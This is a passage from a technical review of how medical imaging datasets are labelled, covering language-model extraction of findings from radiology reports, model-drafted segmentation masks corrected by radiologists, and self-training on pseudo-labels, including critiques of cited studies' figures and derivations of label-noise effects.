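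Projects have made opposite choices about findings that a report does not mention. Prabhu and colleagues told the language model preparing their pretraining text to state that such findings were absent, which they acknowledge adds noise. *ORACLE-CT* (2026) kept a label only if two language models found the same clear answer in the report. It marked all other cases as unknown and excluded them for that finding. Excluding them is safer when reports often omit the finding, provided that enough explicit negatives remain.

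### Types of extraction error

Most extraction errors fall into six groups. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Example | How it shows up in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Pneumothorax: none" becomes present | Too many positives, often from one hospital or one style of report |
| Hedging | "Possible nodule" becomes a definite yes or no | Very few "uncertain" labels compared with a sample that people have read |
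| History taken for present disease | "Treated for pneumonia in May" becomes pneumonia | Positives concentrated in follow-up studies and in patients with long histories |
| Wrong side or site | A left rib fracture becomes a right one | Normal totals, but sides that conflict with the image or with other fields |
| Label granularity | "Nodule" becomes "mass" | One label too common and a related one too rare, with better agreement once they are merged |
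| Invented value | A tumour size appears although the report gives none | Few "missing" values, and quotes that a text search cannot find |

Checking totals is a good way to find the first three, because they push counts in one direction. It does not reveal a wrong side, so someone has to read a sample of reports to find that error.

Rafferty and Rajan show how common such errors can be in public datasets. Two radiologists each checked the labels of 120 X-rays from the Boston dataset MIMIC-CXR, 20 for each of six labels. One disagreed with 58 of the labels and the other with 49. For 120 CheXpert images, they disagreed with 61 and 60 labels.

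The researchers then read the original report wherever at least one radiologist had disagreed with the dataset's label. They counted 71 such cases among the Boston images, but they also say the report supported the radiologist in 61, the dataset's label in 8 and neither in 5, which adds up to 74. They say the radiologists split on 24 images, but if one disagreed with the label on 58 of the 71 images and the other on 49, they must have split on 35.

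These discrepancies do not change the main finding that the labeller had misread the report in most disputed cases. The 61 cases are 86% of the total if it is 71, or 82% if it is 74. The *CheXpert* counts add up to the stated 70, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases.

However, the error rate of nearly half cannot be applied to the full datasets, because the sample had equal numbers for each label and so contained far more of the error-prone ones than they do. The study also treated the datasets' "lung lesion" label as "lung cancer", although a lesion need not be cancer. The radiologists rejected 17 and 14 of the 20 Boston labels in that group. Even without that group, they disagreed with 41 and 35 of the remaining 100.

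### Why agreement between models is not accuracy

A project should test a labeller on reports that experts have labelled independently before running it on a whole archive. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist label 210 randomly chosen reports, and GPT-4o matched 92.9% of these labels. Most of its errors were missed disease, even though it was prompted to count uncertain findings as disease. It missed 12 of 126 diseased cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the 84 others. With a sample this size, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%.

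Comparing several language models with one another is much cheaper because it doesn't require an expert. Prabhu and colleagues had seven models label the same 1,000 reports. All seven marked the finding absent in about 98% of report–label pairs, so raw agreement would have been high however they labeled the rest. Average kappa between pairs of models was about 0.83. It rose to 0.87 after related labels were merged, so some of the disagreement was over which name or level of detail to use.

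These figures show that the labels are fairly reproducible, but not that they are correct. The researchers note that they had no expert labels to measure accuracy against, and that errors shared by all the models would go undetected. All seven models followed the same instructions. If those instructions don't specify how to label "likely atelectasis", every model might mark it as present when the project wanted "uncertain". Kappa would then be perfect for those reports even though every label was wrong. Merging can also hide mistakes, such as recording several nodules where the report describes one.

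Yamagishi and colleagues provide some evidence that language models make the same labelling errors. Radiologists labelled 100 random CT reports, and average F1 against their labels was 95.1% for GPT-5.4 and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. If the models were similarly accurate and made independent mistakes, voting should have removed most of the errors. The small gain suggests that the models shared many errors, though it may also reflect the inclusion of a smaller and perhaps weaker model in the vote.

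In the same study, radiologists reviewed cases where GPT-5.4 disagreed with the dataset's existing labels. They agreed with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 general cases and in 91 of 99 cases involving enlarged lymph nodes. This is good evidence that the existing labels needed correction, but it doesn't measure GPT-5.4's overall accuracy, because the radiologists didn't review cases where both labels were wrong in the same way.

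Low agreement is more informative than high agreement because it points to labels that need a better definition. In the seven-model comparison, agreement was 0.56 for the open-ended "other findings" field and 0.79 to 0.98 for the defined groups.

### Running at scale or training a smaller model

A labeller that passes its test can process the whole archive directly. Alternatively, in distillation, a large "teacher" model labels some of the reports and a smaller "student" model learns from those labels. *CheXbert* was an early example, with the *CheXpert* rules as its teacher. Smit and colleagues also enlarged their set of expert-labelled reports with paraphrases, made by translating the reports into another language and back.

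Weng and colleagues tested distillation on 6,000 English-language radiology reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. The task was to decide, for each mention of 12 alert terms such as "fracture" or "pneumothorax", whether the passage containing it gave any reason to suspect the finding. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 of the reports and agreed with a kappa of 0.957. The three teachers were the language models GPT-5.3 Chat, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

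The researchers trained 1,260 student models, varying the model's design, the source of its labels, and the number of training reports from 42 to 4,200. They tested all of them on another 1,200 reports. Students trained on human labels had a higher F1, by an average of 0.042 with up to 840 training reports and 0.022 with 1,260 or more. The best students trained on human labels scored 0.982 to 0.985, while GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 when used directly with ten examples.

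Some of that advantage may come from learning one annotator's habits, since the same person labeled both the original training and test data. But a student based on BERT also missed more shorthand negations, such as "(–) Metastasis", when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels. It found 66% of them, compared with 97% when trained on human labels, even though GPT-5.3 Chat itself found 97%. A student based on ALBERT lost only about one percentage point.

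The researchers also looked at 29 mentions that an ALBERT student labeled incorrectly when trained on GPT-5.3 Chat's labels, but correctly when trained on human ones. The teacher had made the same mistake in 13 and was correct in the other 16. A project therefore has to test the student separately from the teacher, including on rare ways of writing a negation. A better teacher may not help much, since GPT-5.3 Chat was the most accurate of the three teachers but its students were not significantly better than the others'.

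The main reason to distil is cost. GPT-5.3 Chat labelled the 1,200 test reports in 35 minutes for $21.80, while ALBERT labelled them in 57 seconds for about one cent. At those rates, a million reports would cost around $18,000 with the large model and less than $10 with the small one. For a few thousand reports, the saving would hardly justify training and testing another model.

Distillation is also unnecessary if a project already has enough human labels. Agarwal and colleagues trained BERT-type models on unlabelled reports from two London hospitals, then on 2,179 labelled reports from one of them. The models' average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) in telling normal from abnormal reports was 97.0% at that hospital and 95.5% at the other. Llama 3.0 70B, without training on the labels, reached 97.1% and 94.0%. The second hospital's test set had only 283 reports,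 so the difference there is a few reports.

Better labels can also improve image models trained on them. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) found that *VisualCheXbert* labels produced a better chest X-ray classifier than labels from *CheXbert* or the *CheXpert* rules. *VisualCheXbert* predicts how image readers would label the X-ray, so this result reflects the choice of reference standard as well as how accurately the labeler reads reports.

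### Pathology and oncology records

The same procedure works for other clinical text, but the fields are more varied and many are often missing. In *One state, many questions*, 67% of pathology reports gave a tumour grade, while 18% mentioned whether the tumour had grown along nerves. The project created no label when a report omitted a field. A second language model read 320 of the reports, and where both models gave a value, the values conflicted in only 8 of 1,100 comparisons. Cases where only one model found a value were more common, so a check on this kind of data should measure omissions separately.

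Existing records can be an unreliable standard for testing a labeller. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* used a language model to fill in research forms from radiation oncology notes. The model matched the routinely collected data in 83.8% of test entries and gave a different value in 8.6%. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong, so the model was probably right in some of the cases where the two differed. People can also disagree about how to interpret a report. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, agreement between annotators was 0.88 for necrosis (dead tissue) but only 0.64 for whether a tumour had invaded the fascia, a layer of connective tissue.

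Fields that require a comparison over time are harder to extract than those the text states outright. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* tested locally run models on 300 German reports, using a preregistered analysis plan. No model fell short of human performance by more than the study's preset margin in identifying which organs had metastases, but the models were worse than people at classifying whether the cancer had responded to treatment.

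It therefore makes sense to decide field by field what to automate. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) recommends its models only for selected fields, with other methods for numbers and human review of low-probability answers. Which errors are acceptable also depends on how the labels will be used. The classifier in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), which finds cancer cases for a Kentucky registry, had a false positive rate of 9.7% and a false negative rate of 0.3%. This balance suits a registry whose staff read the selected reports, because they can discard false positives but may never see a case the classifier missed.

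## Drafting segmentation masks with a model and correcting them by hand

A language model can find in a report that a patient has a liver tumour, but the report does not contain the tumour's outline, so someone has to draw it on the scan, slice by slice. Annotators outlined the 150 scans in *WORD* entirely by hand, and collecting, annotating and reviewing them took about 15 months. Most large projects therefore have a model draft the outlines and ask experts to correct them.

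### The correction loop

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Experts outline a few scans by hand.
2. Developers train a segmentation network on those outlines.
3. The network drafts outlines for the next batch of scans.
4. Experts correct the drafts.
5. Developers retrain the network on all the corrected scans and return to step 3.

*AMPLIFAI* (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a dataset of 590 liver CT studies that radiologists annotated in May and June 2026. Besides the main lesion, they outlined three features that help doctors diagnose liver cancer without a biopsy: early brightening after the contrast injection, later darkening, and a thin bright rim called a capsule.

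The radiologists segmented the first five cases by hand. The developers then trained nnU-Net, a version of U-Net that configures itself for each new dataset, and trained a new model after 20, 100 and 200 cases. Every case after the 200th started from the last model's drafts. Nobody went back to the earlier cases, most of which had started from poorer drafts.

A resident and a senior radiologist annotated each case separately. A third radiologist then chose one version, combined the two by union (everything either person marked) or intersection (only what both marked), or sent the case back with comments. Since both annotators saw model drafts, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who annotate without drafts. Kulkarni and colleagues do not report how much time the drafts saved.

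Retraining helps most in the early rounds. *ATLAS* (De Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to outline anatomy in 100 surgical videos. Annotators outlined the first frame of each clip, and a tracking model carried the outlines forward until someone had to correct them. In a test without corrections, the original tracker had a Dice score of 0.77 at the end of a clip. The score rose to about 0.83 after retraining on 10% of the training data and 0.85 after 25%, but using all the data added almost nothing. Two human annotators also agreed with each other at 0.85, so there may have been little left to gain.

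### Choosing a task-specific network or a promptable model

A task-specific network such as nnU-Net outlines the same structures on every scan without anyone pointing to them. It suits a project that needs the same organs outlined on thousands of scans, but developers need hand-labelled examples to train it.

A promptable model, such as SAM, drafts a mask from a user's click or box. It needs no examples from the project and can handle unusual targets. However, a person has to find every lesion first, and any lesion they miss stays unlabelled.

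General models trained on photographs and video perform poorly at this task. Church, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation*, tested SAM2, the successor to SAM, on colon tumours in CT. Prompted with a single point, it had a Dice score of 0.13. A version they adapted to CT lesions reached 0.65.

Promptable models trained on medical images can save a lot of time. In *nnInteractive*, Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues (2025) trained one on 64,518 volumes from more than 120 datasets. A user marks an object on one slice with a point, box, scribble or loose loop, and the model outlines it in three dimensions. For 12 tumours, experts took an average of 179 seconds with the tool and 635 seconds by hand. The median Dice score between the tool-assisted outlines and a specialist's was 0.79, compared with 0.84 between a resident's and the specialist's. The difference was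 not statistically significant, but 12 tumours are too few to show that the two methods are equally accurate.

Church and colleagues avoid new clicks. Radiologists often draw arrows and measurement lines on a scan during routine work, and the adapted model uses these old marks as prompts. Radiologists reviewed its outlines for 60 cancer scans and judged that 62% needed no changes, 25% minor changes and 13% major changes. This produces lesion masks with little extra work, but it covers only the lesions that someone marked. If a project treats the rest of the scan as healthy, it mislabels every unmarked lesion.

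A project can also combine the two approaches by outlining its first cases with a promptable model, then training a task-specific network on the corrected results. Either way, the label definition has to specify what the outline includes. A click on the liver, for example, could mean the liver with or without its tumours.

### TotalSegmentator

Kulkarni and colleagues took their loop from TotalSegmentator, whose developers drafted most of the labels for 1,204 CT scans with one nnU-Net that they retrained repeatedly. Other projects now use TotalSegmentator for their own first drafts, as *MRISegmentator-Abdomen* did for MRI, or for technical checks. Kulkarni and colleagues, for instance, used it to outline the bones in scans taken at different times after the contrast injection. They dropped a case if the outlines overlapped too little, which meant the scans were badly aligned.

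A dataset built this way can pass on the errors of the network that drafted its masks. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *AbdomenAtlas-8K* that TotalSegmentator's labels favour nnU-Net, so nnU-Net would always rank first on that dataset. The concern is reasonable, since a new nnU-Net may reproduce errors that the labels inherited from an old one. But a win for nnU-Net would not prove this bias, because U-Nets may simply be good at the task. When Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch, a U-Net beat Swin UNETR, a different type of network, by 2.5 Dice points on TotalSegmentator's organs and by 8.3 points on a private dataset.

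### How AbdomenAtlas selected scans for correction

Qu and colleagues built the first AbdomenAtlas from 8,448 abdominal CT volumes, most of which had labels for only some organs. They wanted outlines of the spleen, liver, kidneys, stomach, gallbladder, pancreas, aorta and inferior vena cava (the large vein that returns blood from the lower body) in every volume. They trained three networks (U-Net, nnU-Net and Swin UNETR) and averaged their predictions to avoid a bias towards any one network.

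The three networks also showed where a radiologist should look. For each voxel and organ, every network gives a probability p that the voxel belongs to the organ. The researchers added three numbers into what they call an attention score:

- Inconsistency is the standard deviation of the three probabilities.
- Uncertainty is the average of −p log p, which is low when a network is confident.
- Overlap is 1 if the predictions place the voxel in two organs at once, and 0 otherwise.

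Suppose the networks give a voxel probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of belonging to the pancreas. With natural logarithms, the inconsistency is 0.33 and the uncertainty is 0.22, so the score is 0.55 if there is no overlap. If the probabilities are instead 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the score is 0.03. An overlap adds 1 to the score, which is more than the other two terms can add together.

The researchers summed the scores over each scan and ranked the scans by the total. A senior radiologist corrected the top 5%, using a map of the scores to find the doubtful regions. Where a public dataset already had a human label, they kept it. Otherwise they used the radiologist's correction, or the model's draft if there was no correction. They then retrained the networks and repeated the process until the scan at the top of the list needed no correction. On separate scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital, retraining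 raised the Dice score for the aorta from 0.72 to 0.84.

They also used 1,000 of the Johns Hopkins scans to test whether the maps pointed to real errors. On average, the maps marked 93% of the regions where the drafts differed from the human outlines, and 81% of the regions they marked were real errors. The liver had the lowest detection rate, 74%.

This method has two weaknesses. The three networks learned from the same labels, so they can easily make the same mistake with confidence, and the score is then close to zero. Summing over the scan also favours large regions of disagreement, so a complete failure on a small structure may not move the scan up the list.

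### The claim of three weeks

Qu and colleagues say that this procedure took three weeks, compared with 30.8 years for manual annotation. The three-week figure is a calculation that adds 12.5 working days of correction (400 scans at 15 minutes each, or 100 hours) to about 8.5 days of computing. The total of 21 days fits into three working weeks only if much of the computing runs overnight or at weekends.

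The calculation leaves out the last check, in which two junior radiologists, each with three years of experience, looked through the masks in all 8,448 volumes. Even at one minute per volume, this would take 141 hours, more than the corrections.

The estimate of 30.8 years assumes an hour for each of eight organs in 8,000 scans. At the faster pace of the *WORD* annotators, the same work would take 160 to 360 weeks. The procedure would then be about 50 to 120 times faster than manual work, rather than the 533 times the researchers calculate. The time saved is still very large, but most of it comes from leaving about 95% of the scans uncorrected, so its value depends on how good the model's drafts are for those scans.

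The junior radiologists changed only 55 of the 8,448 volumes. Either the remaining drafts were good, or the reviewers accepted mistakes they would have avoided if they had drawn the outlines themselves. Qu and colleagues conclude that the drafts are about as good as human annotations, because when two annotators revised the drafts for six organs in 17 scans, each revision was closer to the draft than to the other revision. But separate edits of the same draft will usually show this pattern even if both leave the same serious error in place, so the comparison does not settle whether the reviewers missed mistakes. A fairer test would have the annotators start from scans without drafts.

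In the first version, the senior radiologist corrected the drafts and the juniors checked the result. Li and colleagues switched these roles for AbdomenAtlas 1.1. Six junior radiologists corrected the drafts under the supervision of four seniors, who then looked through all the final masks. *AbdomenAtlas* (2024) describes an expansion to 20,460 scans from 112 hospitals. It started from a much larger set of manual annotations than the earlier versions, because radiologists outlined 22 structures in 5,246 scans before the semi-automatic stage.

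### Unconfirmed tumour masks

The models behind the first AbdomenAtlas also produced 51,852 tumour masks, covering the colon, liver, liver vessels, pancreas, kidneys and lungs. Most of the scans had neither a pathology report nor an expert's tumour annotation, so Qu and colleagues could not measure how many of these masks were right.

Of 392 tumour-free scans from Johns Hopkins, the models marked kidney tumours in 37 (9.4%), with 161 false masks in total. At that rate, they would draw about 3,500 false kidney tumour masks in 8,448 tumour-free scans. The actual number in AbdomenAtlas could be quite different because its scans come from other hospitals and many show real disease. A radiologist could delete the false masks, but checking each one takes time, and deleting them doesn't add the tumours that the models missed.

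Li and colleagues describe the tumour labels in AbdomenAtlas 1.1 as "pseudo annotations", separately from the organ labels. Users of the dataset can infer little about the quality of the tumour labels from a check of the organ labels.

The same project later had 23 radiologists annotate tumours in the pancreas, liver, kidney, colon, oesophagus and uterus. *Scaling Tumor Segmentation* (2025) presents the resulting dataset, *AbdomenAtlas 2.0*, which has 15,130 tumours in 10,135 CT scans. The dataset also has 5,893 control scans.

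### Where drafts fail

The difference between organs and tumours is especially clear in a set of 150 liver CT scans. In *LiMT*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) drafted the outlines with a model they had trained on LiTS, a public liver tumour dataset. The drafts matched the clinicians' outlines at 89.7% for the liver but below 10% for tumours.

The tumour figure is partly due to a mismatch between labels. LiTS puts all tumours into one class, while *LiMT* separates two cancers and two benign conditions, cysts and haemangiomas (knots of blood vessels). LiTS also has only malignant tumours, so the model had no labelled examples of the benign kinds. Other pre-trained models had higher tumour Dice scores on the same dataset, with 0.55 for an nnU-Net and 0.45 for TotalSegmentator.

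Those scores are still low, and training on *LiMT* itself helped only a little. The best network reached 0.97 for the liver but 0.59 for tumours. Before discussing their differences, the five radiologists who corrected the drafts had an agreement score of 0.88 on lesions, so they outlined them far more consistently than the models did.

Several things make a structure hard to draft:

- **Size and shape.** If a model draws a band three voxels wide but places it one voxel too far to the side, the Dice score is 0.67. The same shift for an object 100 voxels wide gives 0.99. In the surgical videos, the final model scored 0.89 for the liver but 0.35 for arteries and 0.33 for bile ducts.
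- **Rarity.** A network sees few examples of a rare structure, and their variety may be too small for it to learn what they have in common.
- **Low contrast.** If the tissue on both sides of a boundary looks the same, even experts have to guess where it lies. Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling*, cite an earlier study in which a person's repeated outlines of blood in the abdomen reached an average Dice score of only 0.70.
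- **Altered anatomy.** Surgery can remove part of an organ or move its neighbours, while most training scans show the usual arrangement. Disease causes similar errors. The AbdomenAtlas drafts, for example, left out the tail of a pancreas that a tumour had enlarged. Kulkarni and colleagues note that earlier treatment and severe cirrhosis also make liver features harder to isolate.

Scanner settings can affect the drafts even for a large organ. In *LiMT*, the liver drafts scored about 0.90 on 1 mm slices but 0.79 on 5 mm slices. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to LiTS, which has mostly thin slices.

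A project should therefore test its draft masks separately for each structure and major type of scan before deciding how to use them. Common organs in ordinary anatomy may need only selective correction. For tumours, an expert should search the whole scan, because correcting the model's masks will not reveal a tumour the model missed.

### How a high Dice score can hide a missed lesion

The Dice score counts voxels, so a large lesion can dominate it. Suppose a patient has two liver tumours, one of 20,000 voxels and one of 200. Draft A covers 19,000 voxels of the large tumour, adds 1,000 voxels of healthy tissue and misses the small tumour. Draft B covers 17,000 voxels of the large tumour and adds 3,000 voxels of healthy tissue, but finds 150 voxels of the small one.

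| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, all tumour voxels | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Dice, large tumour | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Dice, small tumour | 0 | 0.86 |
| Tumours found | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Draft A has the better overall score even though it misses a tumour. Missing the tumour could change the patient's treatment, while the rougher edge in draft B may not. The missed tumour is even harder to notice in the score if the project scores the liver and its tumours together as one region, because the liver has far more voxels than either tumour.

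Dice also works badly on scans without a lesion. A draft that marks any lesion on such a scan scores 0, whether it marks one voxel or a large region. If the draft is correctly empty, the score is undefined because the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Some evaluations leave these scans out, so they don't measure how often a model marks a tumour on a scan that has none.

For lesions, a project should report the share of lesions found and the number of false ones per scan, and calculate Dice for each lesion separately. A measure of distance between the outlines adds further information. In the surgical videos, major nerves and the spleen both had a Dice score of 0.17. But the distance between the predicted and reference outlines was about 5% of the image diagonal for nerves and 84% for the spleen. The model was apparently drawing nerves in roughly the right place, whereas it often missed the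 spleen entirely. The first error may need a small adjustment, and the second needs someone to notice that an organ is absent. (Some of these classes appear in only a few test clips, so the exact values are uncertain.)

### Time and quality in the haemorrhage pilot

Dreizin and colleagues measured the time drafts save and the quality of the corrected masks. Their pilot, published in July 2023, used 57 CT scans of injured patients, 19 each for bleeding in the chest, in the abdomen and around the pelvis. They had trained an nnU-Net for each kind of bleeding on earlier scans from the same hospital.

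One expert outlined the bleeding from scratch, corrected a medical student's outlines and corrected the model's drafts, with at least two weeks between sessions. Another radiologist graded the resulting outlines from 1 to 9 without knowing who or what had produced them. A grade of 7 or more meant the outline needed little or no editing.

| Method | Median time per scan | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|
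| Student from scratch | 788 s | 6.3 |
| Expert from scratch | 602 s | 7.8 |
| Expert correcting the student | 193 s, plus the student's time | 7.7 |
| Model draft without correction | Not measured | 7.8 |
| Expert correcting the model | 69 s | 8.4 |

Correcting the model's drafts was 2.8 times as fast as correcting the student's and 8.7 times as fast as starting from scratch. The corrected drafts also received higher grades than the expert's own outlines. The expert had sometimes missed small areas of blood, and a draft may have made them easier to notice.

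The benefit depended on the kind of bleeding. For the chest, the expert took a median of 99 seconds to correct the model's drafts and 101 to correct the student's, so the model saved almost none of the expert's time. For the pelvis, the medians were 53 seconds for the model's drafts and 221 for the student's, and the model's drafts had the same mean grade before and after correction (8.5). The pelvic model was trained on 253 scans and the chest model on 77. More training data probably helped, especially since bleeding in the chest is usually easier to outline, but three models are too few to separate the effect of training data from other differences.

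Dreizin and colleagues propose three conditions for using corrected drafts as a reference standard. Correction should save time, a blinded grader should rate the corrected drafts higher than human labels, and the grader should find it hard to tell the model's outlines from a person's. The first two are worth testing in any project. The third is weaker, because an outline can look human and still be wrong. In the pilot, the grader correctly identified the source in only 6 of 18 cases, and in one of the mistakes assumed that the model had missed an area that the expert had left out.

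The pilot had one editor, one grader and one hospital, so it cannot show how much time another team would save. Its times also exclude the time spent outlining 460 scans by hand to train the three models. If a project of 1,000 scans also needed 460 hand-outlined scans for training, it would take about 110 hours of expert work at the pilot's average times, compared with 209 hours for outlining everything by hand. That is 1.9 times as fast, and the advantage would grow as the model drafted more scans.

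## Training on labels that no one has checked

The expert in the haemorrhage pilot needed 69 seconds per scan to correct the drafts. At that rate, a million scans would take about 19,000 hours. Projects of that size therefore train on most of their pseudo-labels without anyone checking them. How well this works depends on the kind of errors in the labels and whether the next model learns to repeat them.

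### How self-training works

In self-training, a model produces labels for its own next round of training. It is a form of semi-supervised learning, which Xu and colleagues describe as combining a small set of labelled images with a larger unlabelled set. The basic algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Run it on the unlabelled cases.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, and treat them as labels.
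4. Retrain on the human labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when accuracy on separate human-labelled cases no longer improves.

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the labels. For N labelled and M unlabelled cases, a typical loss is

L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ (1/M) Σ 1[c_j ≥ τ] ℓ(f(x_j), ŷ_j)

The first term compares the model's predictions f(x_i) with the human labels y_i. The second compares its predictions on unlabelled cases with the pseudo-labels ŷ_j. The bracket equals 1 if the model's confidence c_j reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so a case below the threshold has no effect. The weight λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count compared with the human labels. In segmentation, the same formula applies to each pixel.

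Yamane, Tsuge and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Pseudo Label Selection for Individual Unlabeled Data*, tested a simple version of pseudo-labelling on blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They trained a network on two labelled images and ran it on four or five unlabelled ones. They labelled pixels with a vessel probability above 0.8 as vessel and those below 0.1 as background, and excluded the rest from the loss. They then retrained once, with no separate weight for the pseudo-labels. The table shows Dice scores on the remaining images.

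| Network | Dataset | Labelled images only | With pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | DRIVE | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| U-Net | CHASE DB | 0.730 | 0.809 |
| FR-UNet | DRIVE | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| FR-UNet | CHASE DB | 0.801 | 0.774 |

The pseudo-labels helped U-Net and harmed FR-UNet. The reverse happened on a second task, tracing vessels in three-dimensional photoacoustic images. A model trained on two images is a weak labeller, so self-training may work better in a project with more labelled data. But the project can't assume so, and it needs some human-labelled cases kept out of self-training to check whether it helps.

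### How the model's errors return as training targets

Suppose a model gives a rib shadow a 0.96 probability of being a lung nodule. With a threshold of 0.95, the shadow becomes a positive training case. Retraining then pushes the probability towards 1, so the shadow passes the threshold more easily in the next round. This reinforcement of a model's errors by training on its own labels is called confirmation bias.

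Training can correct an isolated mistake if the model labels most similar cases correctly. For example, if it mistakes one rib shadow for a nodule, the correctly labeled rib shadows can offset the error. But if it mistakes most rib shadows for nodules, training on its pseudo-labels reinforces the error, and only human labels can contradict it.

The threshold can keep mistakes out only if confidence is a good guide to correctness. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a segmentation network's confidence identified failed outlines, meaning those with a Dice score below 0.7. For the 3D network, the AUC was 0.72 on CT and only 0.61 on MRI. Disagreement among five versions of the network, each trained on a different split of the data, identified failures much better, with an AUC of 0.94 on CT and 0.92 on MRI. Neither method could flag a structure that the network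 had missed entirely, because there was no outline to score.

A threshold also changes which cases the model learns from. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays show a rare disease. The model is confident about 855 of the 950 ordinary cases and 10 of the 50 rare ones. After filtering, the rare disease makes up 1.2% of the pseudo-labelled cases instead of 5%, so the retrained model may be even less confident about the disease in the next round.

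In *nnFilterMatch*, Yang (2025) points out that the fixed confidence threshold of 0.95 in FixMatch, a popular self-training method, can also exclude parts of an image from training, including tumour edges, small lesions and rare tissue. Yang's method has no such threshold. Partway through training, it discards the unlabelled cases with the most confident predictions, which Yang argues teach the model little and can reinforce its biases. With 5% of the scans labelled, the method reached a Dice score of 0.896 on a heart MRI benchmark. However, the hard cases it keeps in training are also the most likely to have incorrect pseudo-labels.

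Developers also have to decide how to treat pixels below the threshold. Yamane and colleagues leave them out of the loss. If they are counted as background instead, the model learns to label the uncertain edges of tumours as healthy tissue.

### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Let p be the true probability that a case with a given appearance has a finding. A model trained on many correct labels estimates p and, by the usual rule, calls the case positive if that estimate is above 0.5.

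Now suppose that every label, positive or negative, has the same chance e of being flipped. A case gets a positive label if it is positive and its label stays as it was, or if it is negative and its label flips. The probability of a positive label is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

The model learns q instead of p. When p is 0.5, q is also 0.5, whatever e is. As long as e is below 0.5, q rises with p, so q is above 0.5 exactly when p is, and the decision boundary does not move.

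The result is different if the labeller misses a share m of the true positives and makes no other errors. Then

q = (1 − m)p

and q is above 0.5 only if p is above 1 / (2(1 − m)). With m = 0.4, a case needs a true probability above 0.83 before the model calls it positive. If the labeller misses half the positives or more, the model never calls any case positive.

| True probability p | Learned probability, 20% of all labels flipped at random | Learned probability, 40% of positives missed |
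|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

If one case in ten has the finding, the random flips make 20% of the labels wrong without moving the boundary, whereas the missed positives move it despite making only 4% wrong. False positives move it the other way. If the labeller wrongly marks 20% of true negatives as positive and misses no positives, the model calls a case positive at a true probability of 0.375.

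Kooklan's report-derived knee labels, which missed one of 24 ligament tears but 17 of 35 joint effusions, give an idea of how large the shift could be in practice. Ignoring false positives, a model trained on such labels would call a tear at a true probability of 0.52, but an effusion only above 0.97. (With 58 studies, these values are rough.)

If a labeller misses all positives at the same rate m, a model trained on its labels still ranks the cases correctly, and lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5(1 − m) restores the original boundary. Experts can estimate m by labelling a sample of cases. But labellers usually miss subtle findings more often than obvious ones. If a labeller misses 60% of faint nodules and 10% of obvious ones, a faint shadow with a true probability of 0.8 gets a learned probability of 0.32, while an obvious one with a true probability of 0.5 gets 0.45. The model then ranks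 the less likely nodule higher, which no single cut-off can correct.

The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true label, and that the model has enough data and flexibility to learn q accurately without memorising individual labels. With limited data, random errors do cause harm because they multiply the difference between positive and negative cases by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, the model needs about 2.8 times as many cases to place the boundary equally well. Random errors also distort the model's probabilities. With the same e, a patient with a true risk of 10% appears to have a risk of 26%, which matters if doctors use the number.

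### Random and systematic errors in heart ultrasound

In *Detecting and Refurbishing Ground Truth Errors During Training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images with good outlines of the left ventricle, its muscle wall and the left atrium, and deliberately added errors to the outlines in part of the training and validation data. They removed a piece of a structure, shrank or enlarged an outline, or relabelled one structure as another.

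The random errors affected structures chosen by chance. With the systematic errors, the ventricle was always incomplete, the outlines were always too small, or the muscle wall was always labelled as ventricle. A U-Net trained on these labels was then tested on separate images.

Random errors had little effect, and accuracy fell only gradually as they became more common. Systematic shrinking and relabelling did considerably more harm, although incomplete ventricles did fairly little. This broadly fits the derivation. A pixel that clearly belongs to the muscle wall keeps its correct label as long as fewer than half of the similar training pixels are mislabelled, while doubtful pixels near the edge change at lower error rates.

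The researchers also tried to repair, or "refurbish", the labels during training. They flagged images for which the network's gradients (the signals that adjust it) varied unusually from one pass through the data to the next. Every five passes, they replaced the flagged outlines with the average of the network's recent predictions, which is a form of self-training. The table gives Dice scores for how closely the systematically damaged outlines matched the originals.

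| Systematic error | Before repair | After, 12.5% of images affected | After, 25% affected | After, 50% affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete ventricle | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Shrunken outlines | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Wall labelled as ventricle | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

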